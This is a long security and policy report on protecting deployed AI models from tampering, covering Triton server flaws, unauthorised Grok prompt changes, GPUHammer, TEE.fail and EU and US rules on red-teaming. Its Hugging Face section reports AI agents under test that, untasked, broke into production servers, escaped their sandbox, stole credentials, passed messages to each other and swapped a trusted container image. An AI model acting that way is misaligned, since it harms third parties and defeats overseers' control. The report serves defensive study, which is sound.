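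### NVIDIA's Triton server, 2025

Triton Inference Server is open-source software from the chip maker NVIDIA that loads models and passes users' questions to them. The grid operator could be using it as its serving code. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a post by the security company Wiz, describes three flaws that an attacker on the network could combine to take over the server without a password. The attacker could then steal the model, read users' data or manipulate the model's answers. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, also lists data tampering as a possible effect of the main flaw.

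An attacker who controls the serving software can rewrite an answer after the model has produced it without changing the files on disk, so the hourly hash comparison would still show a match.

The barrier between outside requests and the server's private memory failed. An error message revealed an internal name that should have stayed secret. A feature meant to speed up large requests then accepted that name without checking whether the user was allowed to access the memory it referred to. A red team trying to change one answer would have had more reason to investigate what else the name could be used for than a penetration tester, who might have listed the error message as a minor fault.

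The flaws were found by researchers at Wiz, not by an operator monitoring its own systems. Wiz told NVIDIA on 15 May 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day and released a patch on 4 August, 81 days after the report. CISA's assessment in the database, dated 6 August, records no exploitation. This is only mildly reassuring, because the flaws had been public for just two days.

Each operator also had to install the patch. An operator that took about two weeks to do so, like the federal agency in the SILENTSHIELD case, would have stayed exposed for about 95 days after Wiz's report, and the flaws would have been public for the last two weeks of that period.

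A later Triton flaw, from the hacking contest Pwn2Own, could help an attacker run code with full control of the server. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that NVIDIA received the report on 8 July and that the details came out 43 days later. Details of another flaw, which could only stop the service, came out 138 days after NVIDIA received the report, according to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026).

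NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 16 September lists a flaw that could let an attacker find and use the memory area of the same component that Wiz had attacked. NVIDIA described the likely result as a crash, not a takeover. The August patch may have been incomplete, or the two flaws may have had different causes. Either way, an operator that had repeated only Wiz's attack in August could have wrongly concluded that the component was safe.

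From 4 August, an automatic comparison of the installed version with NVIDIA's bulletins would have identified an unpatched server. This check takes little enough computing to run every day, but it can't detect a flaw that NVIDIA hasn't announced.

For the 81 days before the patch, the operator would have needed tests that don't depend on knowing the flaw. One is to try to reach the model server from an ordinary office laptop. Wiz's attack needed no password, but it did need a connection to the server, which only the control room's systems should have. Another is to assume that an intruder already controls the serving software and test whether anything outside the server would detect tampering. Testers could harmlessly change one answer, for example by adding a marked phrase during a simulator session, and see whether the change is detected.

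### Grok's system prompt, 2025

An employee who can edit a model's instructions can change its behavior without exploiting a software flaw. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

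In a similar incident on 14 May 2025, the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

Neither incident required a change to the weights, so the we, hashes of the weights would have matched before, during and after. The grid operator's manifest includes the system prompt for this reason, but that helps only if something compares the manifest with the prompt the live service is using.

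xAI's review of prompt changes failed. In February, one person was able to put a new prompt into service alone. In its May statement, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, but did not say how, or whether anyone at xAI had tested the process since February by trying to get around it.

Users noticed both changes. The May change was easier to notice because Grok posted the strange answers in public, where thousands of people could see them, and the subject was inflammatory. If someone changed the grid operator's prompt so that the model gave slightly worse advice about one substation, only a few engineers would see the result, and they might assume it was an ordinary mistake.

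xAI removed the instructions quickly. Babuschkin said that the company had reversed the February change as soon as users pointed it out, and the South Africa replies had stopped by the day after they began. Repairing the review process took much longer, since whatever xAI did after February had not prevented the May change.

In May the company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to respond to bad answers at any hour. The checks address the cause most directly. Publication lets outsiders see approved changes and complain about them, but it doesn't prove that the live service is using the published text. The monitoring team would limit the damage from a bad change but wouldn't prevent one.

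In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the bot replied, and said that the underlying model was not the cause. The update had been live for 16 hours. A review that covers only the prompt can therefore miss faults in the program that assembles it and adds other text.

A simple recurring test would have shown the weakness that xAI had in February. Testers use one engineer's account to try to deploy a harmless change, such as an extra space at the end of the prompt, without a second approval. They should try both the normal and emergency procedures, and run some of the tests at three in the morning. If the release system blocks the change, an authorised person can make it directly on a live server to see how long the check against the approved prompt takes to raise an alarm.

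### What the agents changed at Hugging Face, July 2026

The grid operator might download its base model from Hugging Face, which hosts models, datasets and small applications. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to the test, although nobody had told them to attack the company. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities.

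OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It describes agents running code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, taking full control of at least one machine and downloading four private code repositories. The agents had also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. An attacker with those credentials could presumably have replaced models those users had published.

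The public record on whether anyone altered models, datasets or packages is uneven. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also described the company's container images (software packed ready to run) and published packages as "verified clean", but did not explain how they were checked.

Hugging Face published a longer timeline on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed five datasets that seemed to hold material related to the tests and affected no other models, datasets, Spaces or packages. The technology firm noze adds, in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that the images and packages matched their expected hashes.

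| Item | Reported result | Reported method |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | Not stated in the disclosure |
| Container images and packages | Clean | Comparison with expected hashes |
| Internal dataset database | Read but not changed | Not stated in noze's account |
| Source code | Accounts differ | A review, with few details |

The result for images and packages is the strongest because it rests on hashes. "No evidence of tampering" is weaker because it could mean either that Hugging Face compared every model with a copy from before the attack or that nobody saw anything suspicious in the logs. Neither the disclosure nor noze's account describes a comparison of hosted model files with earlier hashes.

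Even that comparison might miss a new model version uploaded with a stolen credential, because the upload looks like the owner's own work and the site will record a correct hash for it. The owners have to say whether they made the change. Hugging Face recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, which leaves much of this check to them.

The agents wrote some data to the site. They published datasets designed to attack it and used another dataset to pass commands to the servers they had taken over. OpenAI also describes them reusing a public dataset repository to store encrypted private data, but doesn't say who owned the repository. "No tampering" is therefore too simple a summary, although none of this is the same as poisoning a popular model.

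The two accounts of the source code are hard to reconcile. According to noze, the agents had write access, but Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reports that the agents did modify a private repository. They proposed adding the change to the main code and triggered an automatic process that ran their test program. The proposal was then closed and its branch deleted, and the change never reached a release or a production system.

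The review may have looked only at what remained afterwards, which would explain the difference, since noze also mentions the proposal. It would also show how someone can make a change, use it and remove it before anyone compares files. At the grid operator, an intruder could replace an adapter at 2:05 and restore it at 2:55, and the hourly comparisons at 2:00 and 3:00 would both match.

Another integrity attack inside OpenAI closely resembles a model swap. Agents there had access to Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages for other machines to use. Beginning on 9 July, they got it to save their own container image under the name of a trusted one. Any server that requested the trusted image could have received and run theirs. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any server had run the substitute. A checkpoint store has the same weakness if servers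 load whatever file arrives under the right name.

Hugging Face may have escaped worse damage mostly because of the agents' goals. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. An attacker who wanted to poison models would have had no reason to be so careful. The absence of altered models is therefore poor evidence that Hugging Face's controls would have stopped such an attacker.

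### Failed controls, missed alarms and repairs

At Hugging Face, the first control to fail was the separation between users' data and the company's own programs. Code hidden in an uploaded dataset could run on the servers that processed it. Ordinary configuration mistakes then let the agents go further. noze reports that one stolen credential gave administrator rights over several clusters of servers because someone had misconfigured a shared account.

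At OpenAI, the agents' test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but it could reach Artifactory, a store for software packages, which could reach the internet. Many of the test programs also shared one Artifactory credential. The agents used Artifactory to reach the internet and to leave each other passwords and instructions.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it.

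They took the store offline that day, and a rebuilt one was running early on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again. The agents later got out through a vulnerability that the repair had not covered. OpenAI had removed the shared credential and blocked the known route, so the rebuilt store would probably have passed a retest with the original attack.

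Hugging Face was faster, but the agents still got in. Its detection system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the company credits it with connecting the signals that revealed the attack. The agents first ran a command on one of its servers on Saturday 11 July, and their activity ended about 46 hours later, after the security team cut their network access. According to noze, several tools raised alarms during the attack, but the system gave them too low a priority.

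Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alarm about different agents started an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

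Hugging Face's investigators first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that they could run on their own servers. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded much of what they stole. Replacing only the secrets found that way would have left the other three-quarters working.

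By 16 July, three days after the agents' last action, Hugging Face had closed the two ways in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials it knew were affected. It had also tightened the rules on what its clusters may run and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. The company was still replacing other secrets as a precaution. It does not report repeating the attack to check the repairs.

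OpenAI needed longer. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories they had used for messages. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the model family mainly responsible had stopped and that its weights were locked down. Then someone found another checkpoint from the same family, which OpenAI shut down on 29 July. An organisation can't lock a checkpoint or check its hash if it doesn't know where that checkpoint is.

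OpenAI's longer-term plan includes automated programs that regularly test whether controls work, traps that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and AI agents that act as a continuous red team. The company argues that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because production systems change quickly and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. That is a good argument for frequent tests, but OpenAI describes them as "regular" and "continuous" without setting an interval.

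OpenAI also estimates in hindsight that its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had already received two alarms before the attack and had not seen what they meant, so another alarm might not have been enough. Paged teams are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this rule could matter more than the monitoring. Under it, someone would have had to justify letting the test continue on 27 June.

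Different recurring tests would have exposed different parts of the failure. Hugging Face could have regularly uploaded a harmless dataset that tries to read a marked file on the processing server. A monthly list of every account with administrator rights might have revealed the badly configured one. OpenAI could have placed a test image with the wrong hash under a trusted name and checked whether a server refused it. It could also have asked a red team to try to escape from the rebuilt environment before letting the agents back in.

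The grid operator can't run most of these tests on Hugging Face, but its own hash comparison should reject a swapped download, even one with the right name from the right account. The operator can test this by pointing its loader at a copy with one changed value. The comparison won't help if someone altered the model before the operator first downloaded it, unless the developer supplied a signed manifest through a separate channel.

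No outside investigator has publicly confirmed that Hugging Face's models were unaltered. The company said it was working with forensic specialists, but noze noted at the end of July that independent confirmation was still missing. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved. Neither task was an inspection of the files that Hugging Face hosts.

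### Changes in accelerator memory

A model that was downloaded intact can still be altered while it is running. In July 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, an attack that changes data in the memory of an NVIDIA accelerator. It exploits Rowhammer, a physical weakness in memory chips. If a program repeatedly reads certain parts of a chip, the electrical disturbance can flip bits, the ones and zeros that make up the data, in neighbouring parts that the program has no permission to access.

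The attacker needs to run a program on the same accelerator as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company shares one chip between customers. The attacker doesn't need physical access. The attack produced eight bit flips on an A6000, a workstation and server card, and none on the two other NVIDIA models tested.

A single flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, in which one bit gives the sign, five set the scale and ten give the detail. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last detail bit changes it to about 0.5005, which hardly matters, but flipping the highest scale bit changes it to 32,768, and every later calculation that uses the weight may go badly wrong.

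A check at loading can't detect this. Imagine that the grid operator's server loads the model at nine o'clock:

1. The loader hashes the files, finds that they match the signed manifest and copies the weights into accelerator memory.
2. At twenty past nine, another program on the accelerator flips a bit in that copy.
3. At ten o'clock the hourly comparison hashes the files on disk, which nobody has touched, and reports a match.
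4. Engineers notice strange answers and restart the server. It loads clean weights from disk, which cures the fault and destroys the evidence.

The missing control was error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair a single flipped bit. This protection is optional on the A6000, and the researchers had turned it off. They told NVIDIA in January 2025. In July the company advised customers to turn error correction on, and noted that some newer chips have such protection built in. According to the researchers, error correction slows the A6000 by up to 10% on AI tasks and reduces its memory by about 6%. Operators may be tempted to leave it off for these reasons.

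GPUHammer is stronger evidence that an attacker can degrade a model than that an attacker can make it behave in a chosen way. The experiment made classifiers much less accurate but did not plant a hidden loyalty or a backdoor. To produce a particular behaviour, an attacker would have to flip the right bits, and the experiment flipped bits in only a few places in the memory. The grid operator's risk is also low if no outsider can run programs on its accelerators, although an intruder who had taken over the Triton server would already have that access.

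The operator can check automatically that error correction is on, and should do so after every driver update, repair or hardware replacement. This confirms only the setting. To test detection, engineers can deliberately change one weight in the memory of a spare server and see whether their checks detect it. A fixed set of questions with known answers may reveal a large error but miss a small one. Hashing the weights in accelerator memory would detect both, but would slow the system somewhat.

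### Forged hardware statements

An operator that rents servers may rely on attestation to show which software is running on them. TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix, undermined that evidence for current Intel and AMD server processors. With equipment costing under $1,000, the researchers recorded the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text, and they used these repetitions to work out secret keys.

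The secrets included the keys that sign attestation statements. With one of those keys, an attacker can produce a statement that the approved software is running in a protected environment when the server is running something else, and a customer who checks the signature will find it valid. The researchers also showed that the attack could defeat the protections of NVIDIA's accelerators, which rely on the processor beside them. The stricter loading design described earlier, in which the loader hashes the same bytes it uses to build the model, runs inside Intel's version of this protection.

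The attacker needs physical access to the server and administrator control of its software. That rules out most outsiders, but not a dishonest data-centre employee or a state that can make the data centre cooperate. A main reason customers pay for this kind of hardware is to protect themselves from the server's operator.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and neither promised a fix. NVIDIA said that physical security reduces the risk. The researchers first told Intel in April 2025, but we can't measure a repair time because the vendors leave the problem to those responsible for the building's security.

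No software test will expose a well-forged statement, because its signature is genuine. The operator can still limit which machines an attacker can exploit by keeping a list of its own processors' identities and rejecting statements from any others. A key taken from a processor bought elsewhere would then be useless. A recurring test would send the checking software a valid statement from an unlisted machine and confirm that the software rejects it.

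The list doesn't help if the attacker gets to one of the listed machines, so the grid operator needs a physical test. A red team could try to enter the server room, open a case and attach a harmless marked device, then see how long it takes somebody to find it. If a cloud company owns the servers, the operator would need its permission, and may have to settle for asking when the company last ran such a test and what happened.

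## What AI laws and company policies require

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a European code of practice that calls for "frequent red-teaming" of their security, but the code doesn't define "frequent". Three US states have passed laws that deal with the security of model weights, but none appears to require testing that security with a simulated attack. European rules for banks, by contrast, specify how long a simulated attack must last and when the bank's repair plan is due.

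Five questions help compare the AI rules. Does the rule cover unauthorised changes to weights, or only theft? Does it require a test attack, or only a review? Does it set how often the test or review must be done? Must the testers or reviewers be independent? Must the company fix the problems they find?

The main duties fall on companies that develop the most advanced models. The grid operator only runs a model, so it has no duties under these rules, but its supplier may. The operator needs to know how much it can assume about a supplier that follows all the rules.

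### The security commitment in the EU code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones on the market. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the text hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

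Commitment 6 of the code requires developers to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. The list does not include unauthorised modification. An outsider who overwrites a checkpoint has gained unauthorised access, so the commitment covers that attack indirectly. It less clearly covers an engineer who installs an altered adapter using write permission they already have on the storage server. Signatories also agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk, so a regulator could reasonably argue that the commitment covers the engineer's change, though reasonable developers could disagree.

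The code exempts a model from the commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense only for theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. The harm from altering a model depends instead on what people use it for, and a control room could rely on a model well behind the best public ones. The developer's duties also end when it publishes the weights, so the code doesn't protect the copies of a public model that other companies run.

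An appendix lists the protections that developers must adopt, or replace with others that achieve the same objectives. They include a registry of every device and location that stores the weights, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption and, where appropriate, hardware attestation. Only people and software that need access to the weights may have it, and developers must check this at least every six months. These measures make tampering harder, but the list omits hash comparison, signature verification and two-person approval of changes, the controls most likely to block or reveal an altered checkpoint.

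The appendix treats sabotage as a kind of insider threat and counts AI models among the possible insiders. Its measure for reducing sabotage is to check the training data for signs of tampering. This check can't detect changes to a finished checkpoint, and it could easily miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

### Tests and repairs under the code

The code requires developers to carry out "frequent red-teaming as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", to check their network and physical access controls and find security gaps. Tests of physical access could include the kind of server-room test needed to address forged hardware statements. The code also requires "periodic personnel integrity testing", which covers the honesty of employees, not the integrity of the weights.

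The code sets specific intervals for other duties. Besides the six-monthly access check, developers must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months and, for their most capable models, usually update a report to the regulator every six months. There is a reasonable case for flexibility on red-teaming, because a company that changes its systems every week needs more tests than one that changes them once a year. But the code could have set a minimum interval and let the regulator adjust it, as the EU did for banks. Without a minimum, a developer could run one red-team exercise every two years and claim that this is often enough for its risks.

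The developer also chooses which attackers to defend against. Its security goal must cover insiders, outside groups other than states, and any other attackers it expects. The goal therefore has to cover foreign states, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely to tamper with a model, only if the developer expects them to attack. A red team that imitates a small criminal group could meet the developer's goal without testing whether its defenses would stop an intelligence agency.

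The code allows a red team to consist entirely of the developer's employees. It calls for outside security reviews only when the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer presumably makes that judgement itself. A company that overestimates its security staff is therefore unlikely to bring in outsiders who could correct that mistake. The code is stricter about tests of a model's capabilities, for which developers must normally use outside evaluators as well as their own staff.

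*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in the chapter as issued by its drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets only general requirements for repairs. In the 12-monthly assessment, the developer must look for cases where it departed from its own framework, explain them, and make a remediation plan if the same thing could happen again. It must also take further measures, such as restricting or withdrawing a model, if the risks become unacceptable. The code doesn't set a deadline for repairing an individual weakness or require anyone to repeat the attack afterwards.

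By the time a developer releases a model, it must normally give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these rules, a report on the model and its security measures. The report must include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Internal red-team reports are not on the list of attachments, so a developer that does all its testing in-house might never show the AI Office a result unless the office asks for one. The report must also contain the system prompt, so after an incident like Grok's, investigators could compare the live prompt with an approved copy.

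### A voluntary code and a binding law

The code is voluntary and creates no binding obligations of its own, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The AI Act is binding, and its Article 55 requires developers of these models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other developers must show it in some other way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, Samwald and colleagues write that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI have also signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

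The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to Malta's data protection regulator, the AI Office can enforce them from a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). If the grid operator's supplier released its model in October 2025, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules against it since August 2026, but if the supplier released it in March 2025, the AI Office must wait until August 2027.

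Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, so the code's vague wording has practical consequences. A developer that has never run a red-team test has clearly broken its commitment, but one that ran a single narrow test last year probably hasn't, even if the test left out the checkpoint store. The AI Office could fix this without a new law by publishing guidance on what "frequent" means and which systems a test should cover. The code's chairs urged it to issue guidance as technology changes and to review the whole text regularly, for example every two years.

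### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines these as developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework.

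*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires the framework to describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This is clearer than the EU code because it explicitly covers modification as well as theft and includes insiders.

The law doesn't define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the term covers the weights of a deployed model. It could mean weights that the developer has not published, which would include those of a model that customers use over the internet. It could also mean weights of a model that has not yet gone into service. The first reading seems better because the law uses "deploy" for making a model available to others, and the legislature could have written "undeployed" if it had meant the second. Still, a developer could adopt the second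 reading and leave its live servers out of this part of the framework.

The wording on weights also leaves out system prompts and serving code, so a framework could fully meet this requirement without covering changes like those to Grok's prompt.

SB 53 does not require developers to test how well they protect their model weights. A developer's framework could promise a monthly check of its hash alarm using a harmless altered file, or it could mention only encryption and background checks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its measures against catastrophic risks, but the developer chooses the assessment. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year, but it can do this by reading the document, without running a test attack on its servers.

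*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, objects that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new version within 30 days of a material change and justify the change, so the public would find out. But a company can still replace a monthly test with "periodic testing" if it gives a reason.

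The penalties may also encourage vague promises. A developer may not make false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that promises monthly tests and skips three may have broken the law, but a prosecutor would find a violation much harder to prove if the developer had promised only "appropriate" testing and done very little. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against specific promises, even though they are more useful to customers.

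ARI favoured the original version of New York's RAISE Act because it required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, instead of letting them decide the content. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

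The text published by the New York State Senate repeats California's wording on weights but requires the developer to describe its practices "in detail". This might make it harder to comply with just a sentence about "appropriate" security. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company that barely meets the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

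Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An unauthorised change to weights counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury or meets another part of the definition. If the grid operator's supplier found that someone had replaced a live checkpoint, and restored the right one before anyone was hurt, it might not have to tell either state. The yearly public summaries that both states plan would then omit such near misses, which could help other companies decide how often to test.

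### The yearly audit in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires large frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the size threshold, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers.

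Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as assessing whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, narrows this to the act's requirements for the safety framework. Neither account includes any attempted break-in. The auditor must get access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These terms are sensible for reviewing confidential documents, but a red team would need access to systems.

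What an auditor can report depends heavily on what the company's framework promises, as two invented companies show. Company A promises to test its alarm four times a year by planting a harmless altered adapter, but does so only three times. Company B promises "strong safeguards against tampering" and never tests its alarm. The auditor could report a deviation at Company A and find nothing to report at Company B, although Company A has the better security programme. An auditor might object that Company B's description lacks the detail the law requires, but companies would probably dispute that case by case.

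The audit could still help with security testing. If a developer has promised quarterly tests, the auditor can ask for the dates, logs and repair records, and notice if an alarm failed in March and nobody retested it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. This assessment could reveal a problem like the one at OpenAI, where on-call staff advised that a test did not need to stop after an alarm.

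Under the independence rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done an audit. The law requires experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Someone could have that experience without knowing how an attacker overwrites a file on a storage server, so a developer that wants a useful opinion on the integrity of its weights should choose an auditor that also has security specialists.

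If the auditor finds material deviations, the report must explain them and recommend improvements. Neither law firm describes a duty to adopt the recommendations or a deadline for repairs. Publicity may encourage action, since the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. A second audit a year later could also show whether the developer had acted on the first. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

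The Illinois audit requirement may not last in its present form. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks it makes the act more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws. The act also lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, if one exists and the state agency approves it.

### A federal bill, the White House accord and an industry control

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, could set a federal standard. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), outside verifiers licensed by a new official in the Department of Commerce would assess whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This would go further than checking whether a company follows its own framework.

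The bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers unauthorised access to weights and their theft, but the summary does not mention modification. The definition is broader than California's in one respect, because unauthorised access counts even if nobody is hurt. If an outsider replaced a checkpoint and the developer restored it before anyone was hurt, the developer would still have to report the break-in. The definition might not apply if an employee with valid access replaced the checkpoint.

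The independent auditors in the White House accord of September 2026 would have good reason to examine the controls that protect a checkpoint, since an altered checkpoint would not work as its designers intended. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could refuse an audit without breaking a law. An auditor could also test only the model's behavior, which might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

People usually quote the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security controls for cloud services, as also calling for an independent assessment at least once a year. A supplier that reports passing one has shown that an outsider reviewed its controls, but the grid operator would still have to ask whether anyone tried to get past them.

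### What the companies promise and what they have shown

Leading AI companies also have their own safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the pattern they share. The companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or automating AI research. When a model approaches a threshold for one of these abilities, the company protects the model's weights more strongly and adds safeguards on its use.

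Basing security on a model's capabilities makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief gains more from a more dangerous model. It works less well for integrity. The grid operator's model might be below every threshold and still cause a blackout if someone altered its advice. A company that bases its integrity controls on capability alone could therefore give too little protection to an older model that hospitals or power companies depend on. The sensible remedy is to also consider who uses the model.

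Outside groups have compared company promises with the EU code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched company practices to the code's measures just as the code came out. A few months later, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared company frameworks with the code's commitments. Such comparisons can show which promises a company has not made, but not whether an engineer there can overwrite a checkpoint.

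Evidence of performance would look more like this invented entry: "On 12 May, testers with one engineer's account tried to replace a live checkpoint. The release system blocked the first two attempts, but the third succeeded through the emergency procedure, and an alarm reached the on-call team after 40 minutes. The company fixed the weakness on 20 May, and the same testers failed to repeat the attack on 3 June." A company could leave out the technical details and still publish the dates, the starting access and the result, all of which are missing from a statement like "We maintain strict access controls."

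Companies have published some evidence, but much of it concerns controls other than weight security. For example, Anthropic's audit of models trained to sabotage the company measured how well people can examine a model, not whether someone could replace it. The transparency reports that California requires with each new model could contain similar results for weight security. Developers must summarise the steps they took to follow their frameworks, but they may remove details for security reasons.

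The most informative evidence on OpenAI is its own account of the Hugging Face intrusion. The EU code calls for a registry of every place that stores weights, but OpenAI at first missed a checkpoint when it locked down the models mainly responsible for the intrusion. The registry may have been incomplete, or the responders may not have used it. The code also lets developers introduce measures in stages or use alternatives, so the late discovery doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its commitment. But it shows why a customer should not treat a signature on the code as proof that a control works.

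OpenAI has since promised "regular" tests of controls, but that promise has the same weakness as the code's requirement for "frequent" red-teaming. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is easier to check, because an outsider with access to the records could compare the times of each alert and pause. Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, committed to red-teaming by signing the code, but customers can't tell from its signature when the last test took place or whether the defenders noticed it.

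The grid operator should therefore question a supplier directly. It can ask when testers last tried to alter a live checkpoint, what access they started with, whether anyone received an alarm, and whether they tried again after the repair. If the supplier answers only with a link to its safety framework, the operator should assume that its own hash comparison may be the only integrity control anyone has tested.

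### Five answers for each rule

The table covers the EU code and the three state laws. A review of a company's framework counts as a review, even when an independent auditor carries it out.

| Rule | Unauthorised changes to weights | Attack or review | Interval | Independence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Not named in the main commitment, but the appendix mentions sabotage | Attack, "as appropriate" | "Frequent", with no number | Outside reviews only if in-house expertise is inadequate | Remediation plans for departures from the framework; retest not stated |
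| California SB 53 | Yes, for "unreleased" weights | Review of the framework | Yearly for the review; not stated for tests | Not stated for the review | Not stated |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for "unreleased" weights | Review of the framework | Yearly for the review; not stated for tests | Not stated for the review | Not stated |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably, since it follows the California model | Review, through a compliance audit | Yearly, from 2028 | Yes | Auditor recommends improvements; the law firms' accounts mention no deadline or retest |

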